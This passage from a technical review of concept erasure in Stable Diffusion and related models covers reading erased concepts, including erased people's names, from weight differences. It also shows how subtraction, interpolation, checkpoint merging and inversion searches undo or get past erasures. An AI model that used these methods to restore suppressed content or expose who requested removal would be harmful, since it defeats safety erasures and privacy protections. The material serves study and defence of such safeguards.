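| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses only the clearest matrix in each group | 84.0% | 94.8% | 88.4% |
| Does not discount what most words share | 76.8% | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| Ranks all words once instead of choosing them in turn | 56.4% | 78.4% | 82.8% |

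TRACER's results on UCE drop only a little when it uses a single matrix. This fits the algebra, since UCE edits every key and value matrix along the same input directions, so additional matrices mostly repeat the same information.

ESD loses the most in all three tests, so its weight differences are harder to interpret than those of closed-form edits. One likely reason is that ESD trains on whole prompts, which all begin with the same start-of-text token, so part of an ESD difference would lie along directions unrelated to the concept. The large loss in the last row probably comes from neighbouring words. If a publisher erases "church" and "violin", "chapel" may outscore "violin" until the program accounts for the part of Δ that "church" explains.

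TRACER's accuracy is sensitive to how it estimates the number of concepts. The complete program recovered the exact set of concepts in 100% of both UCE and ESD checkpoints. With a simpler stopping rule, it did so in only 64% of UCE checkpoints and 72% of ESD checkpoints. With fixed settings instead of ones chosen for each checkpoint, the figures were 84% and 78%.

A correct count shows that after, say, five words, no other word on the list stands out. Δ could still have many weak directions that match no word, and so more directions than there are erased concepts.

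### How large the differences are

The only figure the TRACER study gives for the size of the weight changes is the smallest relative change, about one part in ten thousand. Deng and colleagues give it indirectly, by noting that it is four orders of magnitude above the cutoff below which the program treats a change as numerical noise. Because it is the minimum over all the edited matrices in their experiments, a typical edit could be many times larger. They publish no sizes by layer and no singular values, so the ablations are the closest substitute for a measured spectrum of an ESD difference.

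Rounding can wipe out changes this small both during training and when saving the file. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* describes a first round of language-model experiments that kept the weights in bf16 throughout. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the remaining "update" was a rounding artefact.

In ordinary fine-tuning, Kumari and colleagues found the largest relative weight changes in the cross-attention layers. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of watermarks for image generators, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several unrelated sets of pictures. The layers that changed more than average on one set also did so on the others, perhaps because of the U-Net's architecture. If so, the sizes of the changes depend more on the network than on what it learned, and the information about content is in their directions. For erasure,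 the sizes are even less informative, because the editor usually decides in advance which layers may change.

Qi and colleagues also give evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. They disturbed the weights of a watermarked model and checked whether a detector could still find the watermark. Detection dropped noticeably only when a random disturbance reached 0.009 per weight, but a disturbance of 0.0003 in the worst possible direction already did significant damage.

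### A comparison with personalised models

The best measurements of spectra in image generators come from models that learned something new. *Delta-SVD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to store thousands of personalised checkpoints in less space. Each checkpoint is a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fully fine-tuned on a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular backpack or toy. Because every copy starts from the same original, it is enough to store the original once and a compressed Δ for each subject.

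TRACER computed the singular values of the weight difference Δ for the 282 weight matrices of the U-Net and averaged the results over 30 subjects. The stable rank was about 7.9, against a typical full rank of 570, and the top 19% of singular components held 90% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values). On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer, the stable rank across 12 subjects was about 5.4, against a full rank of 1,256, and the top 7.9% of components held 90% of the energy. The two models differ in architecture as well as size, so this comparison does not show that larger models have more concentrated differences.

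This comparison does not measure erasure. Personalisation trains the whole network on photographs to draw a new subject, while ESD trains chosen layers to avoid a concept the model can already generate. The weight difference from ESD could be more or less concentrated than the differences from personalisation.

Random matrices give the figures a scale. According to *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, an m-by-n matrix of pure noise has a stable rank close to

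mn / (√m + √n)²

which is a quarter of the full rank for a square matrix and more for other shapes. A noise matrix of full rank 570 would therefore have a stable rank of at least about 140. The table adds that paper's results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with both measures as a share of the full rank.

| Matrix | Stable rank | Directions holding 90% of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, in Qwen's shapes | 44% | 72% |
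| Qwen's original weights | 18% | 59% |
| Δ after training Qwen on instructions | 9.7% | 54% |
| Δ after training Qwen on scrambled text | 4.2% | 44% |
| Δ of personalised Stable Diffusion 1.5 | about 1.4% | 19% |
| Δ of personalised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | about 0.4% | 7.9% |

The image models' weight differences are much more concentrated than the language model's. The amount and variety of training may explain much of the gap, since the language model was trained on 10,000 different instructions and each image model on a handful of photographs. A concentrated difference also doesn't show that a model learned something coherent. The most concentrated update among the language-model runs came from training on text whose words were in random order.

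The rank of Δ also depends on the measure used. After instruction training, Qwen's Δ has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Counting every singular value above 1% of the largest gives 97% of full rank, but the stable rank is under 10%. A claim that an erasure is "low-rank" should therefore name the measure.

In the personalised models, the strong directions also produce most of the visible result. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt each Δ from only six components per layer and used a vision model to score how closely the generated pictures resembled the subject. The leading six components scored 0.677, close to the complete checkpoint's 0.707, while six chosen at random scored 0.347. Although training could change every layer, the cross-attention differences were the most concentrated, and those of the feed-forward layers and convolutions were the least. Their measurements on two other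 models, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, don't show how concentrated fine-tuning is when rank is unrestricted, because the personalisation there used a LoRA, which caps the rank.

In other fine-tuned models, the spectrum varies with the task. In *Behemoth*, a single edit used few directions, but making ten edits at once or removing a whole type of relationship between facts gave a much higher rank. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compares a released medical model with the general model it came from and finds a broad change, with average effective ranks of about 478 in the attention matrices and 1,522 in the feed-forward ones. Erasing twenty objects by fine-tuning could be closer to the ten edits than to the single one.

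### When the erased concepts are people

Unlike a list of erased objects, which is harmless, a list of erased people may show who asked for removal. A publisher might erase a few people from a model to protect their privacy. Anyone with the original model can still generate pictures of them, and of everyone else it can depict, but cannot tell from that model alone which people the publisher erased. Deng and colleagues point out that the erased checkpoint reveals this, which lets an attacker target exactly those people.

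UCE adds a direction for any name, so the trace would appear even for a private person whom the original model could never draw. That person would gain nothing from it, and anyone who checked the weights for their name could tell that the erasure had been requested.

The TRACER tests did not include faces because, in preliminary checks, the erasure methods that suppressed a face also damaged unrelated pictures. The weight changes therefore reflected a general loss of ability as well as the erasure of the face. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* reports similar damage after erasing 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model scored 70.6% on recognition of 100 other celebrities who were supposed to stay. After erasure with UCE, recognition was 0% for both groups. With SPEED, it was 0.3% for the erased celebrities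 and 54.4% for the others, and with CEASE, the paper's own method, it was 3.5% and 65.9%. Selective erasure of faces therefore seems possible, which weakens the reason for leaving them out of such tests.

CEASE would probably not hide the names of the erased concepts. One of its two safeguards keeps the anchor fixed, which removes the anchor's share of the input direction (30% in the church example). The other turns the output side of each new edit away from earlier edits and leaves the input side unchanged. A CEASE weight difference should therefore be no harder to read than a UCE one, though the TRACER tests did not include CEASE.

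Releasing a new checkpoint after every removal request would create a further risk. The difference between two successive releases would reflect a single edit, made for a single person, and the release date would show roughly when that person asked. Handling requests in batches avoids this, but TRACER also recovered whole sets of objects.

### Conditions for reading the difference

TRACER needs the original weights to compute how an erased model differs from them. Outsiders cannot do this if a company suppresses concepts before release and never publishes the earlier weights, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 can no longer be protected this way because their original weights are already public.

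The comparison also needs the right original model, and a shared name does not guarantee this. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* found that the published instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a language model, did not descend from the main published version of its base model. A direct comparison exposed the mistake, because the similarity between the two sets of weights was zero. The spectrum of their difference alone would not have exposed it, because the difference looked like an ordinary update. Its stable rank was 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the difference from the true base.

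Deng and colleagues assume that the publisher applies an erasure method to public weights and releases the result. If the publisher also trained the model further, for example to improve its pictures, the weight difference Δ would mix both changes. The paper's tests do not show how well TRACER would separate them.

The program can return only words on its list. The tests used the 1,000 object names and an English word list of about 73,000 entries, neither of which is a directory of people. To identify an erased person, an attacker would have to supply names. Anyone who suspects a particular person can add that name, so the limit mainly protects people whom nobody thinks to check. Deng and colleagues also describe an extension that assembles phrases of up to three words. It uses only words that the text encoder keeps as a single token, so it would miss many unusual surnames. They warn that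 it may return a shorter phrase than the true one, and they report no accuracy for it.

TRACER can also miss erased concepts whose names overlap. Once it has chosen "bear", it drops "polar bear" and every other entry that contains the same word, because those entries would otherwise keep scoring well. If the publisher had erased both "bear" and "polar bear", TRACER would report at most one of them.

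The study tests no countermeasures. A publisher could try to hide the real names by also erasing decoy concepts that nobody had complained about. But the model would lose each decoy concept, and erasing more concepts also does more damage to the rest.

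## Subtracting the difference and interpolating back to the original

TRACER only reads the weight difference. Anyone who has both checkpoints can also subtract some or all of that difference from the edited weights to undo all or part of the edit. Algebra gives the resulting weights, but only experiments can show what images the model produces with them.

### The strength of an edit

Let θ₀ stand for all the weights of the original checkpoint and θₑ for all those of the erased one:

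θₑ = θ₀ + Δ

Subtracting Δ gives θ₀ back. Merging the two checkpoints means averaging them weight by weight. If the erased checkpoint gets a share s and the original gets the rest, the merged weights are

(1 − s)θ₀ + sθₑ = θ₀ + sΔ

Merging with the original, interpolating between the two checkpoints and subtracting part of Δ are therefore the same operation, and s measures the strength of the edit. The original has s = 0, the erased checkpoint has s = 1, and an equal merge of the two has s = 0.5. Values of s above 1 are also valid and move the weights past the erased checkpoint, making the edit stronger than the published one.

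In the two-dimensional church example with no retained concepts, the original matrix sends the church vector to (1, 0) and the UCE edit sends it to about (0.09, 0.91). A half merge sends it to about (0.55, 0.45), a nearly even mixture of church and anchor. UCE could have produced this matrix directly with a larger λ, the penalty on large changes. With one target and no retained concepts, the size of the edit is proportional to 1/(1 + λ), so halving the edit made with λ = 0.1 gives exactly the edit made with λ = 1.2. When some concepts are retained, the match is no longer exact, because changing λ also changes the direction of the edit.

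### Subtracting from a derivative

The algebra is more useful when someone has trained the erased checkpoint further. Suppose a user teaches it a watercolour style, and let N be the change this training makes to the weights. The resulting weights are θ₀ + Δ + N, and there are several ways to weaken the erasure.

| Operation on the derivative | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
| Subtract Δ | θ₀ + N |
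| Subtract part of Δ, leaving a share s | θ₀ + sΔ + N |
| Merge with the original, giving the derivative a share s | θ₀ + sΔ + sN |

Merging with the original weakens the erasure and the new style equally. Subtracting Δ, the weight change from erasure, removes only the erasure, so in theory the model can generate churches again and keep its watercolour style. Subtraction requires the erased checkpoint from before the extra training, because comparing the derivative with the original gives only Δ + N, where N is the change from that training.

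This can fail because the training that produced N started from the erased weights, so N may depend on Δ. In the church example, with the castle vector at (0.6, 0.8), the erasure moved the output for castles to about (0.05, 1.35). Suppose the user then trains on pictures of castles until that output is back at (0.6, 0.8), making the smallest change to the matrix that achieves this. Because the two vectors overlap, this also moves the output for churches from (0.09, 0.91) to (0.42, 0.58), which partly restores the church before any subtraction.

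Subtracting Δ now overshoots, because N already contains a repair for the damage that the subtraction removes. The church vector lands at (1.33, −0.33) instead of (1, 0). The castle vector lands at (1.15, 0.25), further from its proper place than returning to the original weights would leave it. If the user had trained only on the anchor, which this edit does not move, the subtraction would have restored the church exactly and kept all of the new training.

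The network is also nonlinear, so N's effect on the pictures can depend on Δ even if N itself does not. For example, a watercolour style learned in one set of weights may not work the same way in another. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that adding and subtracting weight differences implicitly relies on linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance does not drop suddenly along the straight line between models fine-tuned from the same starting point.

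How the difference was trained matters too. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) examined vision classifiers and found that the weight differences from separate tasks were strongly correlated. Adding a training penalty to reduce this correlation made subtraction remove the unwanted task more thoroughly. On one large model, accuracy on that task fell by a further 10.18 percentage points, with no loss on ImageNet, which was used to test general accuracy. The result concerns classifiers, but correlated differences would also make subtraction less thorough in an image generator.

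### Taking back one erasure out of three

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of restoration on Stable Diffusion in *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models*. They had in mind a legitimate use, in which a model's owner erases several artists' styles, later regains the rights to one, and wants to restore that style without redoing the other erasures.

Separate edits for Van Gogh, Cézanne and Picasso were each trained from the original weights and added together. Leaving out one edit is the same as subtracting it from the combined checkpoint. A classifier then checked 250 images of the style that should have returned, having recognised the original model's versions every time.

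| Style whose edit was left out | Concept ablation | G-CiRs | SepME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 63.6% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Cézanne | 68.0% | 71.6% | 100% |
| Picasso | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |

Concept ablation is widely used and fine-tunes the model to treat the target like a more general anchor, for example "Van Gogh painting" like "painting". Zhao and colleagues' own methods are G-CiRs, which changes the whole cross-attention layers, and SepME, which changes only the key and value matrices. Much like SPEED, SepME keeps each edit from changing the outputs for the other erased concepts.

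The shortfall in the first two columns comes from the Cézanne and Picasso edits, which also damaged Van Gogh's style. Leaving out the Van Gogh edit removes it completely, but the other two remain. With concept ablation, the Cézanne edit alone lowered recognition of Van Gogh to 72.8%, the Picasso edit alone to 68.4%, and the two together to 63.6%. Subtracting one edit therefore fully restores a concept only if the remaining edits did not damage it.

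SepME's clean restoration came with weaker erasure. With all three edits in place, the classifier still recognised Van Gogh in 30.8% of images and Cézanne in 32.0%, compared with 0% and 14.4% for concept ablation. Zhao and colleagues also avoided training one edit on top of another, because removing an early edit would then disturb the later ones. Here too, N depends on Δ, with a second erasure as the further training.

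Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) found in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that concept ablation's weight changes depend mainly on the anchor. Different targets mapped to the same anchor produced highly correlated changes, which also complicates subtraction. If a publisher had erased Van Gogh and Monet separately with "painting" as the anchor for both, subtracting the Van Gogh edit would probably undo part of the Monet edit too.

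### Erasing a concept by subtraction

The same arithmetic can also erase. A task vector is the weight difference that fine-tuning on one task produces. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tune a model to draw the unwanted concept, which gives a task vector τ, and then subtract a multiple of it from the original weights:

θₑ = θ₀ − ατ

Here α is the strength of the edit and plays the same role as s, with Δ = −τ. Lowering α interpolates the weights back towards the original, and adding ατ to the erased checkpoint undoes the edit.

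Pham and colleagues expected subtracting a task vector to erase a concept more thoroughly than methods such as ESD, which train the model to respond differently to the concept's name. They obtain the vector by fine-tuning with an empty prompt, so the edit is not tied to particular words.

They first tested the idea on a toy diffusion model that draws handwritten digits. Its "prompt" is a vector of only eight numbers, so an exhaustive search is possible. They erased the digit 0 in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the model to draw the other nine digits when asked for a 0. In the second, they fine-tuned it to draw only zeros and subtracted the resulting task vector.

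| Toy model | Recognised as 0 when asked for a 0 | Other digits drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Erased by fine-tuning | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Erased with a task vector | 0.4% | 97.3% |

On ordinary prompts the two erased models are almost equally good. Pham and colleagues chose a few evenly spaced values in each of the eight dimensions and tried every combination. With five values per dimension, or 390,625 prompts, they found some that made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability. At every resolution they searched, even the most successful prompt was much less likely to make the task-vector model draw one. They stopped at five values because six would require about 1.7 million prompts.

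### Edit strength in Stable Diffusion

An exhaustive search is impossible in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so Pham and colleagues used Concept Inversion, which searches for an input vector that brings the erased concept back. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object, first when the prompt named it and then with the vector the search found. The averages cover the ten objects from the ESD test.

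| Model | Church, by name | Church, after search | Ten objects, by name | Ten objects, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | – | 77.9% | – |
| ESD | 0.8% | 87.4% | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 10.0% | 82.2% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Task vector | 12.4% | 0.4% | 10.8% | 0.2% |

The search restored churches almost completely after ESD and UCE but not after the task-vector edit. In the last row, however, the plain word "church" produced churches more often than the input found by the search, and the same was true of all ten objects. The search therefore missed inputs already known to work, so its 0.2% is not an upper limit on how often the model can still draw a church. The ESD figure for churches named in the prompt is far below the 54.2% that Gandikota and colleagues measured for ESD-u, probably because the training settings differed.

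Lu and colleagues found the same ordering in a second test. A similar search on their own task-vector edit recovered the concept in 6.2% of images, up from 2.2% with ordinary prompts, while the search on UCE recovered it in 71.2%. But when they masked the middle of a picture of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and asked the task-vector model to fill it in, the result was still recognisable. The model had kept some ability to paint in his style, at least when the rest of the picture provided a strong cue.

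The strength α has to be high for this robustness, but a high α makes the model worse at generating other concepts. At some lower settings, the model no longer produced Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him, but Concept Inversion could still recover it. Raising α further prevented this recovery. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 60.4% of images after the task-vector edit, compared with 71.3% after ESD-x and 75.0% after UCE.

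These results suggest that if someone merged a checkpoint edited this way with its original by lowering α from a high setting, searches would recover the concept before prompts that name it did. A test that uses only ordinary prompts could therefore miss the early stages of recovery.

Pham and colleagues choose α with Diverse Inversion, a method that doesn't rely on a single prompt. It finds 100 input vectors that all make the original model produce the concept. The vectors cover five ranges of similarity to the concept's name and are kept from being too similar to one another. The edited model then generates one image from each vector and one from the name. The Erasure Score is the highest CLIP similarity between any of these images and the name, and the editor raises α until the score is low enough.

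The number of vectors matters because the score depends on the worst case. With fewer than five vectors, a weak edit scored well even though Concept Inversion could still bring back Van Gogh's style. The vectors come from the original model, so they test inputs that worked before the edit, not ones an attacker might find afterwards. Pham and colleagues also used the score to choose which blocks of the U-Net to edit, and leaving the others unedited preserved more of the model's other abilities. The best blocks to edit varied by concept.

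*NegMerge* (2024) tries to make the subtracted difference more precise by fine-tuning several models instead of one and changing only the weights that shift in the same direction in all of them. The method did well across 12 datasets and 4 architectures, although it has no theory to explain why.

### Pictures between the two checkpoints

Partial merging matters most when someone adds only some of the original weights. In the church example, the output moves evenly along the line between the two checkpoints, but the example covers a single matrix.

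Lu and colleagues tracked how images change as an edit grows stronger. They used the same 13 objects and styles as in their other tests, with 25 images for each. At each strength, they averaged the images' CLIP embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise what an image shows) and measured how far this average was from the average for the original model's images.

With task vectors and with gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the concept's images, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the edit strength. With ESD-x and ESD-u it grew sublinearly, with most of the increase at low strengths and little more from stronger edits. Task vectors and gradient ascent tended to replace the concept with one alternative, while ESD produced varied images, closer to what the model draws with no prompt.

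If these curves also described merges, a half merge of a task-vector checkpoint would produce pictures about halfway back to the original. A half merge of an ESD checkpoint would produce pictures still more than halfway from the original, so bringing the church back would take a larger share of the original weights. The inference is sound for task vectors, because changing α moves the weights along the same line as merging. It is weaker for the other methods, because Lu and colleagues describe the sweep as following erasure during training. Training usually takes a curved path, so a checkpoint from halfway through is not the same as a half merge.

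Lee and colleagues tested the merge itself by interpolating between a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and versions of that model with a concept erased. The model was fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object, and a matching classifier could identify each more than 98% of the time. In their wider study, they mostly erased concepts with concept ablation.

For many concepts, the classifier's accuracy stayed near 100% for most of the way from the original to the erased model, then collapsed to 0% at a threshold that varied by concept. A threshold that late lies past the midpoint, so a half merge of the two models would bring such a concept back at nearly full strength.

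The softmax in the cross-attention layers may help explain such a jump. Suppose that at one position in the picture, the key for "church" scores 8 points higher than the only other key in the original model and 2 points lower in the erased one, and that this difference changes evenly in between.

| Edit strength s | Lead of "church" over its rival | Share of attention on "church" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% |
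| 0.5 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |

Halfway through the edit, the word has lost only about 5% of its influence, and most of the loss comes in the last third. These invented numbers only illustrate that equal steps in the weights can produce a sudden change in the output. A real U-Net has many such layers and runs dozens of times per picture, which could make the change more sudden or more gradual.

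The sudden return also suggests that the edit suppressed the concept without removing the model's ability to draw it. If undoing a small part of the edit restores the whole concept, that part is unlikely to have held all the information needed to draw it. The gradual decline under task vectors, by contrast, is consistent with a gradual loss of the ability itself.

The two studies found different patterns of change. Lu and colleagues found that the pictures change early with ESD, while Lee and colleagues found that little happens until late. The methods and measurements also differ, and a CLIP distance can grow while a classifier still recognises the concept. Averaging may also hide jumps. If each of 25 images switched abruptly but at a different strength, the average would change smoothly. On their project page, Lu and colleagues describe the transitions when Van Gogh's style is erased as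 more abrupt under ESD than under task vectors. A publisher therefore cannot predict from the size of a merge how much of a concept will return, and would have to test each concept and method.

The interpolated models can usually still draw everything else. Lee and colleagues made random changes to the original weights and measured how quickly the training gradient for retained concepts changed. Small changes to the weights hardly affected the gradient, so they do little harm to those concepts, but larger changes had more effect.

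### Mode connectivity in unlearning

Research on other kinds of models has also found thresholds. Two trained networks are mode-connected if a path through weight space joins them without a barrier, which is a point where the loss rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. They are linearly connected if that path is a straight line, and each point on the line is then a merge of the two networks.

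Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied this idea to unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. They tested language models, as well as classifiers for images, drug interactions in text, and statements about pairs of photographs. None of their models generated images, so the results only suggest what an erased Stable Diffusion might do.

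Along much of the path from the original model to the unlearned one, the interpolated model behaved much like the original, and strong forgetting began only near certain points. On a test involving news articles and books, the ability to repeat passages word for word faded before knowledge of their content, so knowledge would return before exact wording on the way back. If an image model followed a similar order, a painter's general style might return before his individual paintings, but nobody can infer that from results on text.

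Cheng and Amiri also interpolated linearly between unlearned models and models retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. For most methods, forgetting changed unevenly along the path, even when the two models performed about equally well on other material. They conclude that most unlearning methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. Making the same comparison for churches in Stable Diffusion would require retraining the whole model without images of churches, which is very expensive.

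Merging two models that have both forgotten the same thing differs from merging one of them with the original. If one checkpoint sends "church" to the anchor "building" and another sends it to "lake", averaging their matrices sends the word to a mixture of building and lake, and restores no more of the church than either edit had left. Cheng and Amiri's measurements on language models are broadly consistent with this. When two copies of a model had gone through the same unlearning method with different random seeds, the path between them was mostly smooth, with an average largest barrier of 3.0 points on the forgetting measures. The average rose to 8.8 when only one copy had learned its examples in a planned order, so the two copies also need to have been trained in similar ways.

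However, smoothness is a poor indicator of quality. Some methods gave a smooth path between two models that had both forgotten poorly. Leakage of private information could also vary widely along a path while the other measures barely changed.

Merging checkpoints that have each forgotten something different does bring the threshold back into play. Lee and colleagues erased concepts independently and merged the results, to avoid the damage that builds up when a publisher erases one after another. A plain average of n such checkpoints has the weights

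θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Averaging n checkpoints leaves each edit at 1/n of its strength. That is half strength with two checkpoints and about 8% with 12, which is probably too weak for many concepts, judging by the interpolation results. Lee and colleagues instead used TIES-Merging, which drops the smallest changes in each checkpoint before combining the rest. Of the general-purpose safeguards they tried, merging best preserved the other concepts. They warn that the merging weights must keep every erased concept above its own threshold.

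## Diffusion Soup: averaging an erased checkpoint with other models

An erased checkpoint can also be merged with models other than the original. People who make AI art have long averaged the weights of different community checkpoints to get better pictures. If one of them has had a concept erased, the merge weakens the erasure, even if nobody wanted the concept back. The reason averaging works also helps explain how much of the erasure remains.

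### Why related checkpoints can be averaged

Averaging two networks trained from scratch usually produces a useless one. The hidden units of a layer have no fixed order, so a unit that responds to arches in one network may line up with one that responds to water in the other. Checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base keep the base's order. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that they can also be linearly connected.

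Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues, in *Diffusion Soup* (2024), worked out what this means for diffusion models. If fine-tuning changes the base weights θ₀ by a small amount δ, the network's noise prediction changes almost linearly:

ε(θ₀ + δ) ≈ ε(θ₀) + Jδ

Here J holds the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. For two checkpoints with changes δ₁ and δ₂, it follows that

ε(θ₀ + ½δ₁ + ½δ₂) ≈ ½ε(θ₀ + δ₁) + ½ε(θ₀ + δ₂)

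Averaging the weights of two models gives roughly the same result as running both and averaging their predictions at every denoising step, but takes only the compute of running one. The approximation gets worse as the checkpoints move further from the base model.

The formula also suggests that the averaged model favours pictures that are probable under both models. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to scale, the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image, so averaging two predictions gives the gradient for √(p₁p₂), the geometric mean of the two distributions. Training one model on all the data instead gives the ordinary mean, which keeps pictures that are probable under either model. The result is only approximate even if the network is exactly linear, because adding noise to a geometric mean is not the same as taking the geometric mean of two noised distributions.

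### Adding and removing data

Biggs and colleagues fine-tuned nine copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, each on about a thousand attractive pictures from one category, such as animals, food or vehicles. They averaged the nine models' weights and compared the result with one model trained on all the pictures. In the table, TIFA measures how closely a picture matches its prompt, and Image Reward predicts how much people would like it.

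| Model | TIFA | Image Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 85.5 | 0.30 |
| Electronics model alone | 85.9 | 0.42 |
| One model trained on all nine sets | 85.5 | 0.34 |
| Plain average of the nine | 86.2 | 0.45 |
| Average chosen step by step for TIFA | 86.5 | 0.44 |

In a second test, Diffusion Soup used five sets of pictures chosen for their looks. As the number of sets grew, the Image Reward of the model trained on all the data fell from 0.53 to 0.37, while that of the averaged model rose to 0.59.

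Removing a data source is simple. If checkpoint i has share k in the average, the new weights are

(w − k wᵢ) / (1 − k)

Each model was trained separately from the base, so none of the others depends on the one removed. Leaving out any single category lowered Image Reward from 0.45 to 0.44 at worst. This test shows that the rest of the model still works after the removal, but not that the model forgets the category. The formula removes everything learned from the category's pictures, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 could already draw electronics before this training, so the averaged model still can.

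Averaging also dilutes what one model has learned. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures reproduced some of them almost exactly. When Biggs and colleagues averaged it with the animal model, the result kept the cartoon style but no longer copied the pictures. Averaging had halved the weight change from the Pokémon fine-tuning, which left enough for the style but too little for exact copies.

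### How averaging dilutes an erasure

Suppose a user averages an erased checkpoint, θ₀ + Δ, with a sibling, θ₀ + M, that someone fine-tuned from the same original to draw watercolours. The result is

θ₀ + ½Δ + ½M

The merge leaves both the erasure and the watercolour style at half strength. When k checkpoints are merged equally and only one is erased, the erasure's weight change Δ shrinks to Δ/k. If every partner descends from the erased checkpoint, each contains Δ, and the average keeps all of it. The effect therefore depends on the partners' ancestry, which the person merging may not know.

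Half an erasure need not mean that half the images show the concept. Take an edit that makes the model treat "church" like the anchor "building", and a sibling that draws churches as well as the original does. If the geometric-mean argument holds, the merged model draws from a mixture of the two prompts, and the odds of a church multiply:

odds after merging = (odds in the original)^(1 − s) × (odds in the erased model)^s

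Here s is the erased checkpoint's share of the average. The table assumes that the original draws a church 98% of the time and another building the rest of the time. It compares a mild erasure, which leaves churches in 10% of images, with a strong one, which leaves them in 1%.

| Checkpoints merged | Strength of the erasure | Churches after mild erasure | Churches after strong erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
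| 1 (erased only) | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 87% | 74% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 91% | 85% |

These values are calculated for an idealised model. The mild erasure loses most of its effect in the first merge, because an ordinary picture of a church is also a plausible picture of a building. An erasure with an anchor such as "lake" should keep more of its effect, since few pictures of churches are plausible pictures of lakes.

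ESD should behave differently, because it trains the model to steer away from the concept. Let g be the pull that the word "church" has on the original model's noise prediction. ESD with η = 1 trains the model toward a pull of −g. Averaging it equally with one sibling, whose pull is +g, would give zero, so the word would have no effect and the merged model would draw what it draws without a prompt. Averaging it with two siblings would give a pull of g/3, and with three siblings g/2.

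The two calculations fit the interpolation results but don't fully explain them. Lee and colleagues mostly used concept ablation, which relies on anchors, and the concept often survived until late in the edit. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found that pictures changed early under ESD. Both experiments interpolated or trained from a single original, with no sibling fine-tuned on something else. A sibling fine-tuned on medieval architecture might have a stronger tendency to produce churches than the original, so averaging with it would undo the erasure faster.

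### Merging several erasures into one model

Publishers can also erase concepts by merging models. They train a separate LoRA for each concept and combine the LoRAs into one model, which avoids retraining for every new request. Averaging the LoRAs weakens each one, just as averaging whole checkpoints does. Adding them at full strength avoids this, but they can then interfere with each other.

For two edits that each use one direction, Δ₁ = u₁v₁ᵀ for "church" and Δ₂ = u₂v₂ᵀ for "castle", the sum changes the output for the church vector c₁ by

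u₁(v₁·c₁) + u₂(v₂·c₁)

The second term is the interference, which comes from the same overlap that made the church edit affect castles in the two-dimensional example. It is zero only when v₂ is at right angles to c₁.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *MACE*, which erases up to 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method first edits the key and value matrices in closed form, much like UCE. This edit targets the words around the concept's name, because the text encoder spreads the meaning of a word like "church" over the rest of the prompt. MACE then trains one LoRA per concept to reduce the attention that the concept's name receives in the part of the picture where the concept appears. Finally, it fuses the LoRAs.

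For the fusion, the program passes the text vectors for each concept through that concept's own LoRA and records the outputs. It then solves for a single matrix W* that reproduces all the recorded outputs while leaving other text vectors unchanged:

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖W*eᵢⱼ − (W′ + Δᵢ)eᵢⱼ‖² + λ Σₚ ‖W*eₚ − Weₚ‖²

Here eᵢⱼ are the text vectors for concept i, W′ is the matrix after the first step, Δᵢ is the LoRA for concept i, and eₚ are the vectors to preserve. The sum leaves out the castle LoRA's effect on the word "church" because only the church LoRA supplies the church targets. This is again a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution.

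The ablation erased 100 celebrities and kept 100 others. Each figure is the share of images in which a face recogniser identified the right person.

| Version | Erased celebrities | Retained celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First step only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With LoRAs combined by a weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With LoRAs fused by the formula | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Complete MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |

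The complete version also trains the LoRAs mostly on the later denoising steps, when a face takes on its identity. Lu, Wang and colleagues write that the weighted sum weakens the erasure, but in their results the sum erased almost everyone, including two-thirds of the people it should have kept. This over-erasure is surprising because the weights in their formula add up to one, so with 100 equal weights each LoRA would act at 1% strength. Either the test used larger weights than the formula suggests, or the LoRAs had a large part in common.

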